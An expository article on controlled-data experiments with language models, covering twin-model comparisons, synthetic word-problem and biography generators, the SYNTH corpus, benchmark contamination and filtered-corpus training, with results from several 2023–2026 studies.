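# Controlled training data as a test of what AI models can learn to do

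## What controlled-data experiments are and what they can test

In a controlled-data experiment, researchers train an AI model on data whose relevant content they control, so that they can trace a change in the model's abilities to a change in the data. They mostly do this with language models, the systems behind chatbots. The method suits questions that finished commercial models leave open. Did a model fail at a task because its training text lacked the right examples, or because models of that kind cannot learn the task? How many examples does an ability need? Does later training create a skill or only bring out one that was already there? Many of the models are much smaller than commercial ones, with around a hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), because every comparison requires at least two training runs.

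### How training proceeds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. After trillions of these adjustments, the network can handle spelling, grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, although nobody programmed in rules for any of them.

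Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large and very broad body of text. Mid-training usually continues next-token prediction on narrower material, such as mathematics and code. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between the other two, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Post-training turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

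*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI published in full. The models were trained in stages, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion to prepare them for long documents, followed by post-training. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips, which the paper estimates cost $2.75 million. A researcher who wanted to know what one part of the data contributed to that model would have to spend most of that money again.

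### Why an ability is hard to trace to its source

When a model trained on web text solves a logic puzzle, it may have learned a general method, or its training data may have included thousands of similar puzzles or the same puzzle with its solution. The score is the same in each case, so researchers could tell them apart only by examining the training data.

Outsiders rarely have that data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure of the kind EU law requires, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and lists only categories for the sites that OpenAI's own crawler visited. OpenAI also used earlier models to produce training examples for areas where material was scarce. So even if a type of puzzle never appeared on the web, the model may have trained on it. Orr (2026), in *What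 Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, judges the early disclosures under the Californian and European laws broad and vague. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

This overlap occurs in practice. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, when probed, three leading models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, could each reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the 500 real software problems in a popular test. After finding this, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test.

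Publishing the corpus is of limited help, because reworded test problems are hard to filter out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open Olmo 3 data for reworded versions of test problems. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive-programming test, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They then fine-tuned models on data containing reworded test items at about the rate they had estimated for the real corpus, 4 in 10,000. On MuSR, a reasoning test, scores rose by 10 to 11 points even on problems whose duplicates were not in the fine-tuning data. Their search had found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data, so this result shows what contamination at that rate can do, not how it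 affected Olmo 3's own score.

Even when a test is uncontaminated, the training corpus contains thousands of kinds of document, any of which might have contributed to the ability. For this reason *LECAT* (2026), a study of how models learn what is typical of a category, went from testing open models to training small ones from scratch. It added statements about invented categories ("valins" are poor, "pezzdens" are fast) to the training text at a fixed rate.

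### Comparing two training sets

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) describes a controlled pretraining experiment as one that trains models from scratch to isolate the effect of a targeted change. The simplest version needs two models, called twin models, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, one trained with an ingredient and the other without.

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter design from 2019, on 100 million tokens of web text and tested it on a rule about the word "ever". English allows "Only the students whom the teacher liked have ever complained" but not "The students whom only the teacher liked have ever complained". In these sentences, "ever" needs an "only" that governs it, and an "only"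 inside another clause does not. Given pairs of sentences that differ in this way, the model assigned the higher probability to the correct sentence in 20.9% of pairs. Chance would give 50%, so the model clearly favored the incorrect sentences.

The researchers then trained the same model design again from scratch, replacing 1% of the web text with documents that another language model had written for the experiment. Each document contained the construction somewhere in ordinary-looking prose. The million replacement tokens included only about 3,000 sentences with the construction. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 69.4%.

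That rise can be attributed to those sentences only if everything else stayed the same. Renduchintala and Bhatia kept the settings and the total number of tokens fixed, and they replaced text rather than adding it, so the improved model did not simply get more training. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) warns that unless researchers cap both training sets at the same size, they can mistake a difference in quantity for a difference in content. Even with this precaution, any machine-written prose might have helped because it is tidier than web text. To test this, Renduchintala and Bhatia also trained a model with 1% machine-written text that did not target the construction. It scored 17.0%, worse than the model trained on web text alone.

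Chance is harder to exclude. Two runs on identical data end with somewhat different scores if their starting parameters differ, so a gap of a few points between single runs means little. A gap of 48 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the intermediate results look less reliable. When the researchers varied the amount of special material, 0.01% of the tokens gave 41.9% accuracy and 0.1% gave only 31.0%. They suspect that the material interacted with the rest of the corpus, but noise between runs seems at least as likely.

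They repeated the experiment for nine grammatical patterns, all of which the baseline model got wrong more often than right. Eight improved, and they conclude that scarcity of data was the main bottleneck for those eight. That seems generous, because only four finished clearly above 50%. Two ended within about two points of 50%, and the other two stayed below it. In these last four cases, the new sentences weakened the model's wrong preference but didn't replace it with the right rule.

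Researchers have four main ways of setting the content of the data:

- They write a generator, a program that produces every training example from settings such as difficulty or wording.
- They take real text and remove everything of one kind, then see which abilities survive.
- They keep only text from before a certain date and test the model on what people found out later.
- They leave a realistic training run almost untouched and add a measured amount of one material, as Renduchintala and Bhatia did on a small scale and as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with ten experiments in a single run.

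Fully synthetic data gives the tightest control. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) uses it because researchers can measure how hard each token of natural text was to learn, but can hardly change the mixture of difficulties while holding the rest of the training fixed. With a synthetic data generator, they can change the mixture by adjusting a single setting. The drawback is that synthetic data differs from the text on which commercial models train.

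### The vocabulary of the tests

Much of this research tests whether a model can combine familiar primitives. A primitive is a single operation or fact, and composition means using two or more of them to solve one task. The letter puzzles in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) are an example. One primitive replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. Solving a puzzle that requires both operations in a row is composition.

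A test item is in-distribution if it comes from the same range as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from outside that range. For a model trained on APPL, APPL is in-distribution. PALP has the same letters in a new order, so it tests whether the model can recombine what it has learned. APPY is out-of-distribution because it contains a letter that the training inputs lacked.

The range can also be defined by difficulty. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems and pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on those that needed 2 to 10 operations. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were just outside the range, and those with 15 to 20 were far outside it. They can also vary the subject matter, since the same calculation can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in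 a school.

These labels are clean only because the researchers know what is in the training set. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) points out that it is hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for models with massive pretraining. Its researchers therefore trained a model on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, and used misspelt words as the unfamiliar input.

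A language model usually samples its answers at random from the probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% but, if the attempts are independent, a pass@128 above 99%. A high pass@128 shows that the model can produce a correct answer, even if its pass@1 is too low for a user to rely on it.

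### Three meanings of "boundary"

A claim that a model "cannot" do something may be about one finished model, a recipe for training data, or an entire kind of model, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Good testing is enough to find out what a finished model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A bad prompt or too few samples can hide an ability, so testers have to work on elicitation, which is the prompting, sampling or light training that brings out what a model can already do.

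Testing a claim about a data recipe requires training models on that recipe and on variations of it. Zhang and colleagues varied how often a story setting appeared in pretraining, always in easy two-operation problems, and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning. When the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to apply their arithmetic to it during reinforcement learning. At 1% they did, even on problems with 20 operations. Since the architecture and reinforcement learning were the same throughout, the failure at 0.1% was due to the data recipe.

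The broadest claim is that an architecture, under a given training method, could never learn the task from any data. A proof might establish this, but no number of failed runs can, since the next dataset might succeed. The standard example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any digit changes the answer. The architecture of nearly all current language models is the transformer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random starting parameters almost surely has many strings for which flipping any single digit leaves its output unchanged, and it concludes that parity is unlearnable at such lengths.

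This is a limit on learning, which differs from a limit on what the network could represent if someone set its parameters by hand. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of actual training. Several of these theories class parity as hard because, on their assumptions, no setting of the parameters would compute it. In the experiments, small transformers could not fit even their training examples, a finite list that a large enough network could memorise. Altabaa and colleagues take this as evidence that training fails to find a solution, rather than that no solution exists. The theories also assume that the model answers in one pass. A transformer that is allowed to write out intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation, given enough steps.

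A single model that does a task is enough to refute the claim that models cannot do it, whereas a model that fails leaves the question open. For example, one of the seven theories implies that models cannot do a simple lookup task, which requires finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and reporting what followed it. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that did this task on inputs longer than any in their training data.

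The grammar experiment shows why these meanings need to be kept separate. The score of 20.9% is good evidence that the baseline model lacks the rule for "ever". It is weaker evidence about web text as a recipe, because Renduchintala and Bhatia also report 57.8% for the same design after training on 10 billion tokens of it. It is no evidence about the architecture, since GPT-2 Small reached 69.4% once the data changed. The results for a pattern involving reflexive pronouns such as "herself" are more striking. GPT-2 Small scored about the same with a hundred times more web text (36.2% against 37.2%), and Llama-3 70B, a far larger model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%. With 1% of targeted text, GPT-2 Small scored 78.9%, though someone who saw only the earlier figures could easily have concluded that such models do not learn the pattern. Renduchintala and Bhatia did not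 test whether the same shortage explains the larger model's failure.

The ninth pattern, another rule about reflexives, went from 49.0% to 46.0% and did not reach 50% at any dose. The experiment supports the claim that GPT-2 Small, trained on 100 million tokens with 1% of targeted text, does no better than chance on these sentence pairs. It does not show that language models cannot learn the rule, because the researchers tried one architecture and no dose above 1%, and they suggest that the model may need many more examples. A claim about what a model cannot learn therefore has to specify the data, the scale, the training method and the test.

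## Building a synthetic training set with known ingredients

The surest way to know what a training set contains is to write the program that generates it. Zhang and colleagues' word problem generator is a good example because its output reads like English, while every number and relation comes from a structure they chose. They built it on GSM-Infinite, an earlier program that generates arithmetic word problems.

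### From a graph to a word problem

The program begins with a dependency graph. Each point in the graph stands for a quantity, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second quantity depends on the first. Some quantities are assigned numbers, and the others are calculated by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. The arrows never form a loop, so the program can compute every value in order until it reaches the answer to the problem.

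Here is a small graph of this kind, made up for illustration:

- There are 3 lions in South Zoo. This is a given number, so no arrow leads to it.
- There are 2 more elephants than lions in South Zoo. One arrow leads here, from the lions.
- The total number of animals in South Zoo is the lions plus the elephants. Two arrows lead here.
- Cedar Valley has twice as many elephants as South Zoo has animals. One arrow leads here, from the total.

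The researchers control difficulty through the number of operations, which the paper's appendix defines as op(G) = |E|, the number of arrows in the graph G. The zoo graph has four arrows, so it gives a four-operation problem. A pupil would count only three calculations (3 + 2, 3 + 5 and 2 × 8), because adding two quantities takes one calculation but two arrows. A ten-operation problem can therefore need fewer than ten calculations, so the study's operation counts are not directly comparable with those of studies that count steps differently.

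Next, the program picks a story template, which supplies the names and determines which relations the text states. The zoo template might produce this: "The number of lions in South Zoo equals 3. The number of elephants in South Zoo equals 2 more than the number of lions in South Zoo. The number of elephants in Cedar Valley equals 2 times the total number of animals in South Zoo. How many elephants does Cedar Valley have?" The text doesn't state that the total is the lions plus the elephants, so the model has to supply that relation. A school template could turn the same graph into a problem about elementary schools and high schools in two towns, and the answer would still be 16.

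The generator can also reverse a problem by giving the number of elephants in Cedar Valley, 16, and making the number of lions in South Zoo the unknown. With x lions, South Zoo has 2x + 2 animals, so 2(2x + 2) = 16 and x = 3. The graph is the same, but the model has to solve an equation.

Finally, the researchers decide which problems go into each stage of training. For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, spread evenly over stories about zoos, schools and film festivals. Half of the problems had 8 to 10 operations. Mid-training focused on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but a fifth of it went to easier problems so that the model would not forget them. The researchers varied the range of operations used in reinforcement learning.

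The program also discards any problem whose full text, including the solution, exactly matches another's, within a stage or across stages. This filter is weak, since the zoo problem with 4 lions instead of 3 would pass it. That hardly matters for tests on longer problems, because a 15-operation graph cannot be a copy of a 10-operation one. But within the training range, a good score may be partly due to graphs that the model has already seen with other numbers.

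### Checking every step against the graph

Along with each problem, the generator writes a solution, with one step for each quantity. For the zoo problem it would run roughly as follows:

- Define lions in South Zoo as a; so a = 3.
- Define elephants in South Zoo as b; so b = a + 2 = 5.
- Define total animals in South Zoo as c; so c = a + b = 8.
- Define elephants in Cedar Valley as d; so d = 2c = 16.

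A model trained on such solutions writes its own in the same form, and a second program turns the model's solutions back into graphs. For every quantity in the true graph, this program checks whether the solution defines it, whether the definition uses the right earlier quantities, and whether the value is correct. Process accuracy is the share of quantities that pass all three checks. Zhang and colleagues count a solution as correct only if its process accuracy is 100% and the final answer is right.

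Suppose a model gets a and b right and then writes d = 2b + 6 = 16. The answer is correct only by luck, because the solution omits c and computes d from the wrong quantity. The process accuracy is 2 out of 4, so the solution fails, although an ordinary test that checked only the answer would have passed it.

This strictness means the program rejects some correct reasoning. A model that wrote d = 2(a + b) = 16 would fail because it skipped c, since the program allows extra steps but not merged ones. The program also relies on the fixed wording of the steps, which is reasonable for a model trained only on such text but would be much less so for a commercial chatbot. Zhang and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because they wanted to know whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do, and rewarding correct answers alone can also teach a model to reach them by invalid steps.

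### Symbols or stories, one skill or several

With stories, researchers can test whether a skill learned on problems about zoos carries over to problems about schools, which they can't do with bare symbols. But a model that can do the arithmetic may still fail because it misreads the text. Allen-Zhu (2025), Part 4.1 of a series of controlled experiments called *Physics of Language Models*, leaves out the stories. One of its tasks also uses a dependency graph, but the model sees only pairs of symbols and has to work out which ones a given symbol depends on, so neither vocabulary nor arithmetic can explain a failure.

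Allen-Zhu also argues for testing one skill at a time. Ordinary text mixes skills, so a model can reduce its average prediction error by memorizing quickly while its reasoning stays poor. With one skill per dataset, one design can score 90% and another 5%, where ordinary benchmarks might show a very noisy two-point difference. The argument is convincing for comparing architectures, but less so for studying how skills combine, which requires a dataset with more than one skill. The problems of Zhang and colleagues require several at once: reading, finding the relevant facts, supplying unstated relations and calculating.

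Researchers also have to choose between training from scratch and starting with an already trained model. Training from scratch lets them know exactly what the model was trained on, but limits its size and breadth. The small model of Zhang and colleagues has a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and learned no English beyond the templates. An already trained model may be far larger and is fluent from the start, so it needs only a little extra training on the new material. But if it then shows the ability, the ingredient may have been in its earlier data. An already trained model is therefore better for confirming a result than for finding its cause.

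### When a memorized fact becomes retrievable

An older experiment shows that seemingly trivial details of the data can matter a great deal. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) asked why a model that has memorized a fact may be unable to answer a question about it. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program turned these details into six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", followed by a sentence about her childhood in Princeton.

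They trained a version of GPT-2 Small from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"). They then tested it on the same questions about the other half. Its training data included these people's biographies but no questions about them. Because the people are fictional, the model could not have learned the answers anywhere else.

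| Pretraining data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One biography per person, facts in random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| Five rewordings, each in random order | 96.6% |
| One biography per person in fixed order, with the questions about half of the people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

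In the first row, the model had memorized the biographies almost perfectly. It could continue each one correctly but could not answer questions about it. A larger model trained for longer, with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes through the data, also failed with every fine-tuning setting the researchers tried.

The fixed order explains much of this. Each person's name appeared once, at the beginning, followed by the birth date. By the time the model had to predict the employer, it had also read the birth date, city, university and major, and could identify the employer from that combination. It never had to connect the employer with the name, which is all that a question supplies. The model had some success only with the birth date, which came straight after the name and which it retrieved in 33% of cases.

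Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation by applying a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from the network's internal state, at several points in each biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, it identified the employer almost perfectly at the first point tested, before the text had given any of the six facts. Because shuffling had made the preceding facts unreliable for predicting the employer, the model could depend only on the person's name.

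Mixing questions into pretraining (the last row of the table) worked well even with single biographies, but the mixture had four questions for every biography, and a higher share of questions worked even better. Ordinary training corpora contain a far smaller share of questions. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the first Llama model took only 2% of its training tokens from Stack Exchange, a collection of question-and-answer sites.

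In another version, they added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and left the single biographies of the original people as they were. They fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. So the model could retrieve a fact that appeared in only one biography because other facts of the same type had appeared in several. Replacing the celebrity biographies with general text from books and Wikipedia improved the model's English but did not have this effect.

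The celebrity experiment shows that the earlier failures came from the training recipe. The same kind of network can retrieve facts on request, even when it is trained on the same biographies of the people in question. Without that experiment, someone might have concluded from the failure after 1,350 passes with a larger model that such networks can store facts but cannot retrieve them. The models are small and old by now, but Allen-Zhu and Li cite a later study that confirmed their results on Llama-7B. Rewriting training text with a language model has since become common.

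### Five tasks that isolate single skills

The biographies test one kind of ability, the storage and retrieval of facts. For comparing architectures, Allen-Zhu wanted a broader set. The tasks had to need several layers of processing, which excludes simple copying. They also had to be solvable without written intermediate steps, so that the score would reflect what the network computes internally. That led to five tasks:

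- Depo tests the depth of reasoning. The model reads a shuffled list of links (A leads to B, B leads to C) and has to name the symbol that comes, for example, eight links after A.
- Brevo tests its breadth. The model reads the arrows of a dependency graph and lists everything that a given symbol depends on, in an order where each item comes after the ones it needs. To get even the first item right, it has to have worked out the order of the whole graph.
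- Capo measures how many facts a model can store. It uses fake biographies again, between 50,000 and 2 million of them, and expresses the result in bits per parameter.
- Mano tests calculation with memorized facts. The model learns arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 22, where results wrap around after 22, and then evaluates nested expressions in one go. For (5 × 6) + (4 − 9) the ordinary result is 25, so the answer is 2. The multiplication and addition tables are not in the prompt, so the model has to have learned them.
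- Lano tests the handling of nested structure. An artificial grammar produces sequences of hundreds of symbols, and the model has to write new ones that obey the grammar. Single symbols are ambiguous, so looking at neighboring symbols is not enough to tell which rule applies.

Every model in a comparison gets the same data and the same number of training steps. A low score therefore means that the design learned the skill too slowly for the training budget, and Allen-Zhu warns against reading it as inability. In Capo, for example, each biography appears only 100 times, because earlier work had found that the differences between architectures largely disappear with 1,000 repetitions.

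The main discovery was a small component that Allen-Zhu calls a Canon layer. A transformer passes information between tokens through attention, which searches the whole preceding text and is therefore an indirect way to retrieve the previous word. A Canon layer takes a weighted mix of the internal representations of a token and the three tokens before it, and adds the result to that token's representation. On one version of Depo, a standard transformer scored close to zero at four links, but with Canon layers it exceeded 50% at eight links.

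### Whether the small results held at scale

A result from models of about 100 million parameters trained on lists of symbols might mean little for a system trained on web text. Allen-Zhu first checked by training models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common scale in university research. Canon layers had no visible benefit for a standard transformer. But runs that differed only in random seed could be 4 points apart on one common benchmark and 9 on another, so the experiment could not have detected a gain of a point or two.

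In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, at about $100,000 for each of the largest runs. In all four settings for transformers, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on the average of 13 benchmarks. The gains were modest, from 66.9% to 67.7% at 8 billion parameters, but the model of that size with Canon layers needed about 28% fewer tokens to match the other's final score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The earlier null result had come from an experiment that was too noisy. The later study used more tokens and better text, and Allen-Zhu cannot tell which of these changes made the difference.

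Two other predictions, both about linear models, also held. Linear models compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory instead of searching all of it. On the synthetic tasks, the simplest of them caught up with a more elaborate one once both had Canon layers, and the same happened in the large runs. The synthetic tasks had also shown that linear models were unreliable at looking things up in their input. In the large runs, they matched or beat transformers on the standard average. But when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text between a birth year and a question about it, the linear models answered correctly in 72% to 98% of cases, while the transformers stayed at 99.5% or above.

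One prediction, the earlier paper's conclusion that adding Canon layers never hurts, failed at 1.3 billion parameters. With Canon layers, the linear model Mamba2 scored 2 to 3 points lower on MMLU than without them, and it stayed behind for the whole second half of training.

The small experiments were good at predicting which design would do better, but not how well any design would do. Transformers with about 100 million parameters learned to follow eight links when their data was full of such chains, while the large models could barely follow two. Allen-Zhu gave the large models three people's birth years, matched each of these people with someone else born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of the second group. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The transformers with 8 billion parameters were right about 50% of the time, but they lost most of their advantage over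 guessing when 500 tokens of background text were added. No other model did reliably better than guessing. The tasks given to the small and large models are not identical, but the contrast suggests that a trillion tokens of web text contain too few examples of this skill. Allen-Zhu recommends adding some early in pretraining.

This is encouraging evidence for small synthetic experiments, but the same researcher made the predictions and ran the tests, and each design had only one run at each learning rate.

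### Control at the scale of a whole corpus

Training on text generated from templates cannot produce a chatbot. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities, describes an attempt to keep some control over the data while training a general model. The dataset, SYNTH, has almost 80 billion tokens, all synthetic and based on a fixed set of about 58,000 articles, mostly from Wikipedia.

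Language models wrote the text in two stages. In the first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 81,000 examples of questions, answers, reasoning and other exercises, which the researchers used to fine-tune smaller models based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In the second stage, one of the smaller models wrote questions about each passage, and another answered them using the passage and a related one. The pipeline used every passage 100 times. To keep the questions varied, a program randomly chose settings for each one, including its type, difficulty, language and the kind of person asking. Other parts of the pipeline added arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

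The researchers trained a model with 600 million parameters on SYNTH and compared it with two twin models, one trained on Wikipedia text and the other on educational PDF documents. The SYNTH model averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests. The others averaged 26.1% and 25.1%, even though they had received extra post-training to teach them the answer format and the SYNTH model had not. This is weak evidence about the effect of particular ingredients because the datasets differ in almost every respect. The total computing also differed. Pretraining took a similar amount for all three models, but the SYNTH model used 2,379 GPU-hours when its share of the computing used to write the data is included, compared with about 945 and 1,019 for the others.

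In a narrower and more informative comparison, the researchers trained the model again on SYNTH with the reasoning removed and the questions and answers unchanged. The multiple-choice average hardly moved (41.8%), but scores fell from 45% to 35% on a test about nuclear engineering and from 42.6% to 33.5% on one about common misconceptions. Such a comparison requires a corpus with separable parts. Each version was trained only once, so chance may account for some of the difference in scores.

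SYNTH also reduces the tradeoff between training from scratch and starting from an existing model. At first, the 600-million-parameter model never called an external tool. After further training on synthetic examples of such calls, it got 53.1% right on a standard test. Because its earlier training data is public, the researchers can attribute this ability to the added examples with much more confidence than if they had started from a commercial model.

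SYNTH also has substantial limitations. Models trained on it know little beyond the chosen articles and do worse on tests that reward broad web knowledge. The selection reflects the interests of English-language Wikipedia, and the researchers list code and long tasks with many steps as future work. For a controlled experiment, the most serious limitation is that language models wrote the sentences, even though the researchers chose the passages and settings. As a result, nobody can account for every relation in SYNTH the way Zhang and colleagues can for their problems.

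### Common faults and how to find them

Generated data can contain a shortcut, a regularity that lets a model answer correctly without learning the skill. The fixed sentence order in the biographies was one, and the probe exposed it. Simpler checks should come before a probe, such as scoring a model that gives everyone the same answer. In the biographies, the work city is always the city of the employer's headquarters, and 13.7% of the companies are in New York, so a model that always answers "New York" can appear to know something about each person. Allen-Zhu and Li report the score of this constant guess beside their results. If a suspicious regularity remains, researchers can remove it and train again, as Allen-Zhu and Li did by shuffling the sentences. Checking each reasoning step against a graph catches shortcuts that lead to right answers through wrong reasoning.

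A model can also learn shortcuts in how it behaves. If every question in the training data has a confident answer, the model learns that questions always have one. About 20% of the questions in SYNTH's main pipeline therefore call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply.

Templates produce a narrow range of wording, and using a language model instead does not by itself fix this. *It's All Training* reports that one large model, even when given varying instructions, still wrote questions in a narrow range of phrasings and formats, so the researchers fine-tuned a separate model to write questions and chose its settings at random. Testers can check whether a result depends on the training data's wording by using a phrasing that the data lacks. The main test of SYNTH's factual knowledge begins "What do you know about", and none of 5,000 sampled training questions contained those words.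 Allen-Zhu and Li instead repeated their experiments with biographies that a Llama model had written in freer prose, and they found the same pattern, so it did not depend on their templates.

The second set of biographies also illustrates the third fault, in which the model that writes the data adds an ingredient of its own. The researchers gave Llama six facts about an invented person, Nicole Kevin Pratt, including her employer, Procter & Gamble. Llama included all six in its biography but added a promotion to vice president, a husband and three children. The filter discarded texts that lacked a required fact but let additions through. The additions did little harm here because the test covered only the six facts, which Llama could not have learned beforehand. With real subjects, the model that writes the data may well have already learned the test answers. It can also pass on habits of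 reasoning that no one specified.

The SYNTH researchers asked their largest model about 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the chosen articles. It declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of subjects in the training set. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable statements were correct, compared with 82% for subjects in the training set. So the model mostly knows about the subjects of the chosen articles. But a search of the training text found the titles of 298 of the 600 subjects, many of them as common phrases or parts of other names. For the remaining 302 subjects, 55% of the checkable statements were still correct. Some of these will be safe guesses from the name, and others may be knowledge that came from Gemini or Gemma, but a search for titles can't distinguish between them.

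Invented facts avoid that problem for knowledge, but not for style or reasoning. For those, the best check is to train a second model on text that the same writing model produced without the ingredient under test, as in Renduchintala and Bhatia's grammar experiment. If the second model also improves, the writing model added something to the text that the researchers had not listed.

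## Removing material from real text to see which abilities survive

Adding one kind of text to the training data can show that it is enough to produce an ability. To find out whether the ability depends on that kind of text, researchers remove all of it from ordinary text and train a model on the rest. If the removal was complete and the ability survives, the model must have learned it from something else. Most of the disagreement in this line of work is about whether the removal was complete.

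A careful experiment has five steps:

- The researchers define the direct evidence for the ability, meaning the training examples that show the tested pattern itself.
- They write a filter, a program that finds these examples and deletes them. (A cutoff date is a filter too, though a crude one.)
- They audit the filter by reading a sample of text for examples it missed.
- They train a new model from scratch on what remains.
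- They compare it with a model that lost an equal amount of text chosen at random, since losing text of any kind can lower a score.

The remaining text can still contain indirect evidence, which consists of related patterns from which a model could infer the missing one.

### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, applied the procedure to an unusual English construction. The number usually comes before the adjective, as in "five beautiful days", but speakers also accept "a beautiful five days", where the singular "a" goes with a plural noun. Only about 0.02% of utterances contain this pattern in BabyLM, a 100-million-word corpus meant to be comparable to what a person encounters while growing up.

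Misra and Mahowald searched for these utterances with a pattern based on each word's part of speech. They then ran a much looser search, for any "a" or "an" that came before a number and a plural noun, and read the results by hand. They refined the pattern until it matched 17 of the 18 real cases in the last batch, missing only one in which the writer had put "pound" but evidently meant "pounds". The final version found 2,448 cases.

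In the test, a model had to rate the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, one with the adjective and number swapped ("a five beautiful days") and three with a word missing. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus succeeded in about 70% of cases, and models trained without the 2,448 utterances still succeeded in 47%.

To test whether a few missed examples could explain that 47%, Misra and Mahowald simulated a leaky filter. They replaced 300 of the phrases with a scrambled version, such as "five beautiful a days", and tested whether models picked up the scrambled order. The 300 examples made almost no difference. But this test may understate the effect of missed examples, because the corpus contains many phrases related to "a beautiful five days" that could reinforce a few leftover examples, and none related to the scrambled order. Also, 18 hand-checked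 cases are too few to establish that the filter missed no more than 300.

Removing related phrases as well gave better evidence for generalization, because examples of the phrase that the filter missed would not explain the results. Some of these related phrases, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", also treat a plural quantity as a single thing. When Misra and Mahowald removed about 63,000 utterances of this sort along with the phrase itself, the models rated the phrase lower than when about 572,000 random utterances were removed. Removing "the beautiful five days" and similar phrases, which look much closer to the target, had almost no effect.

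### Fifteen filters and an average that hides a lot

In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) describes a broader study that he carried out with Abhinav Patil and others under the name "filtered corpus training". They wrote 15 filters for a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million tokens and cut all the resulting corpora to the same number of sentences. They trained five transformers and five LSTMs (an older type of network) on each filtered corpus and on the unfiltered one, 160 models in all. They tested the models on sentence pairs from BLiMP, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not.

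One test pair is "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". The verb has to agree with "sketch", although "lights" is nearer. The filter for this test deleted every sentence with a phrase like "of lights" attached to its subject, which removed 18.5% of the corpus. A model could still learn from other sentences that verbs agree with their subjects, and it could learn that a sketch of lights is still a sketch from similar phrases later in a sentence. The transformers lost 7.9 points of accuracy on this test. Across all 15 filters, they lost an average of 4.6 points on the tests that the filters targeted. Patil, Jumelet and their colleagues concluded that language models can generalize from indirect evidence.

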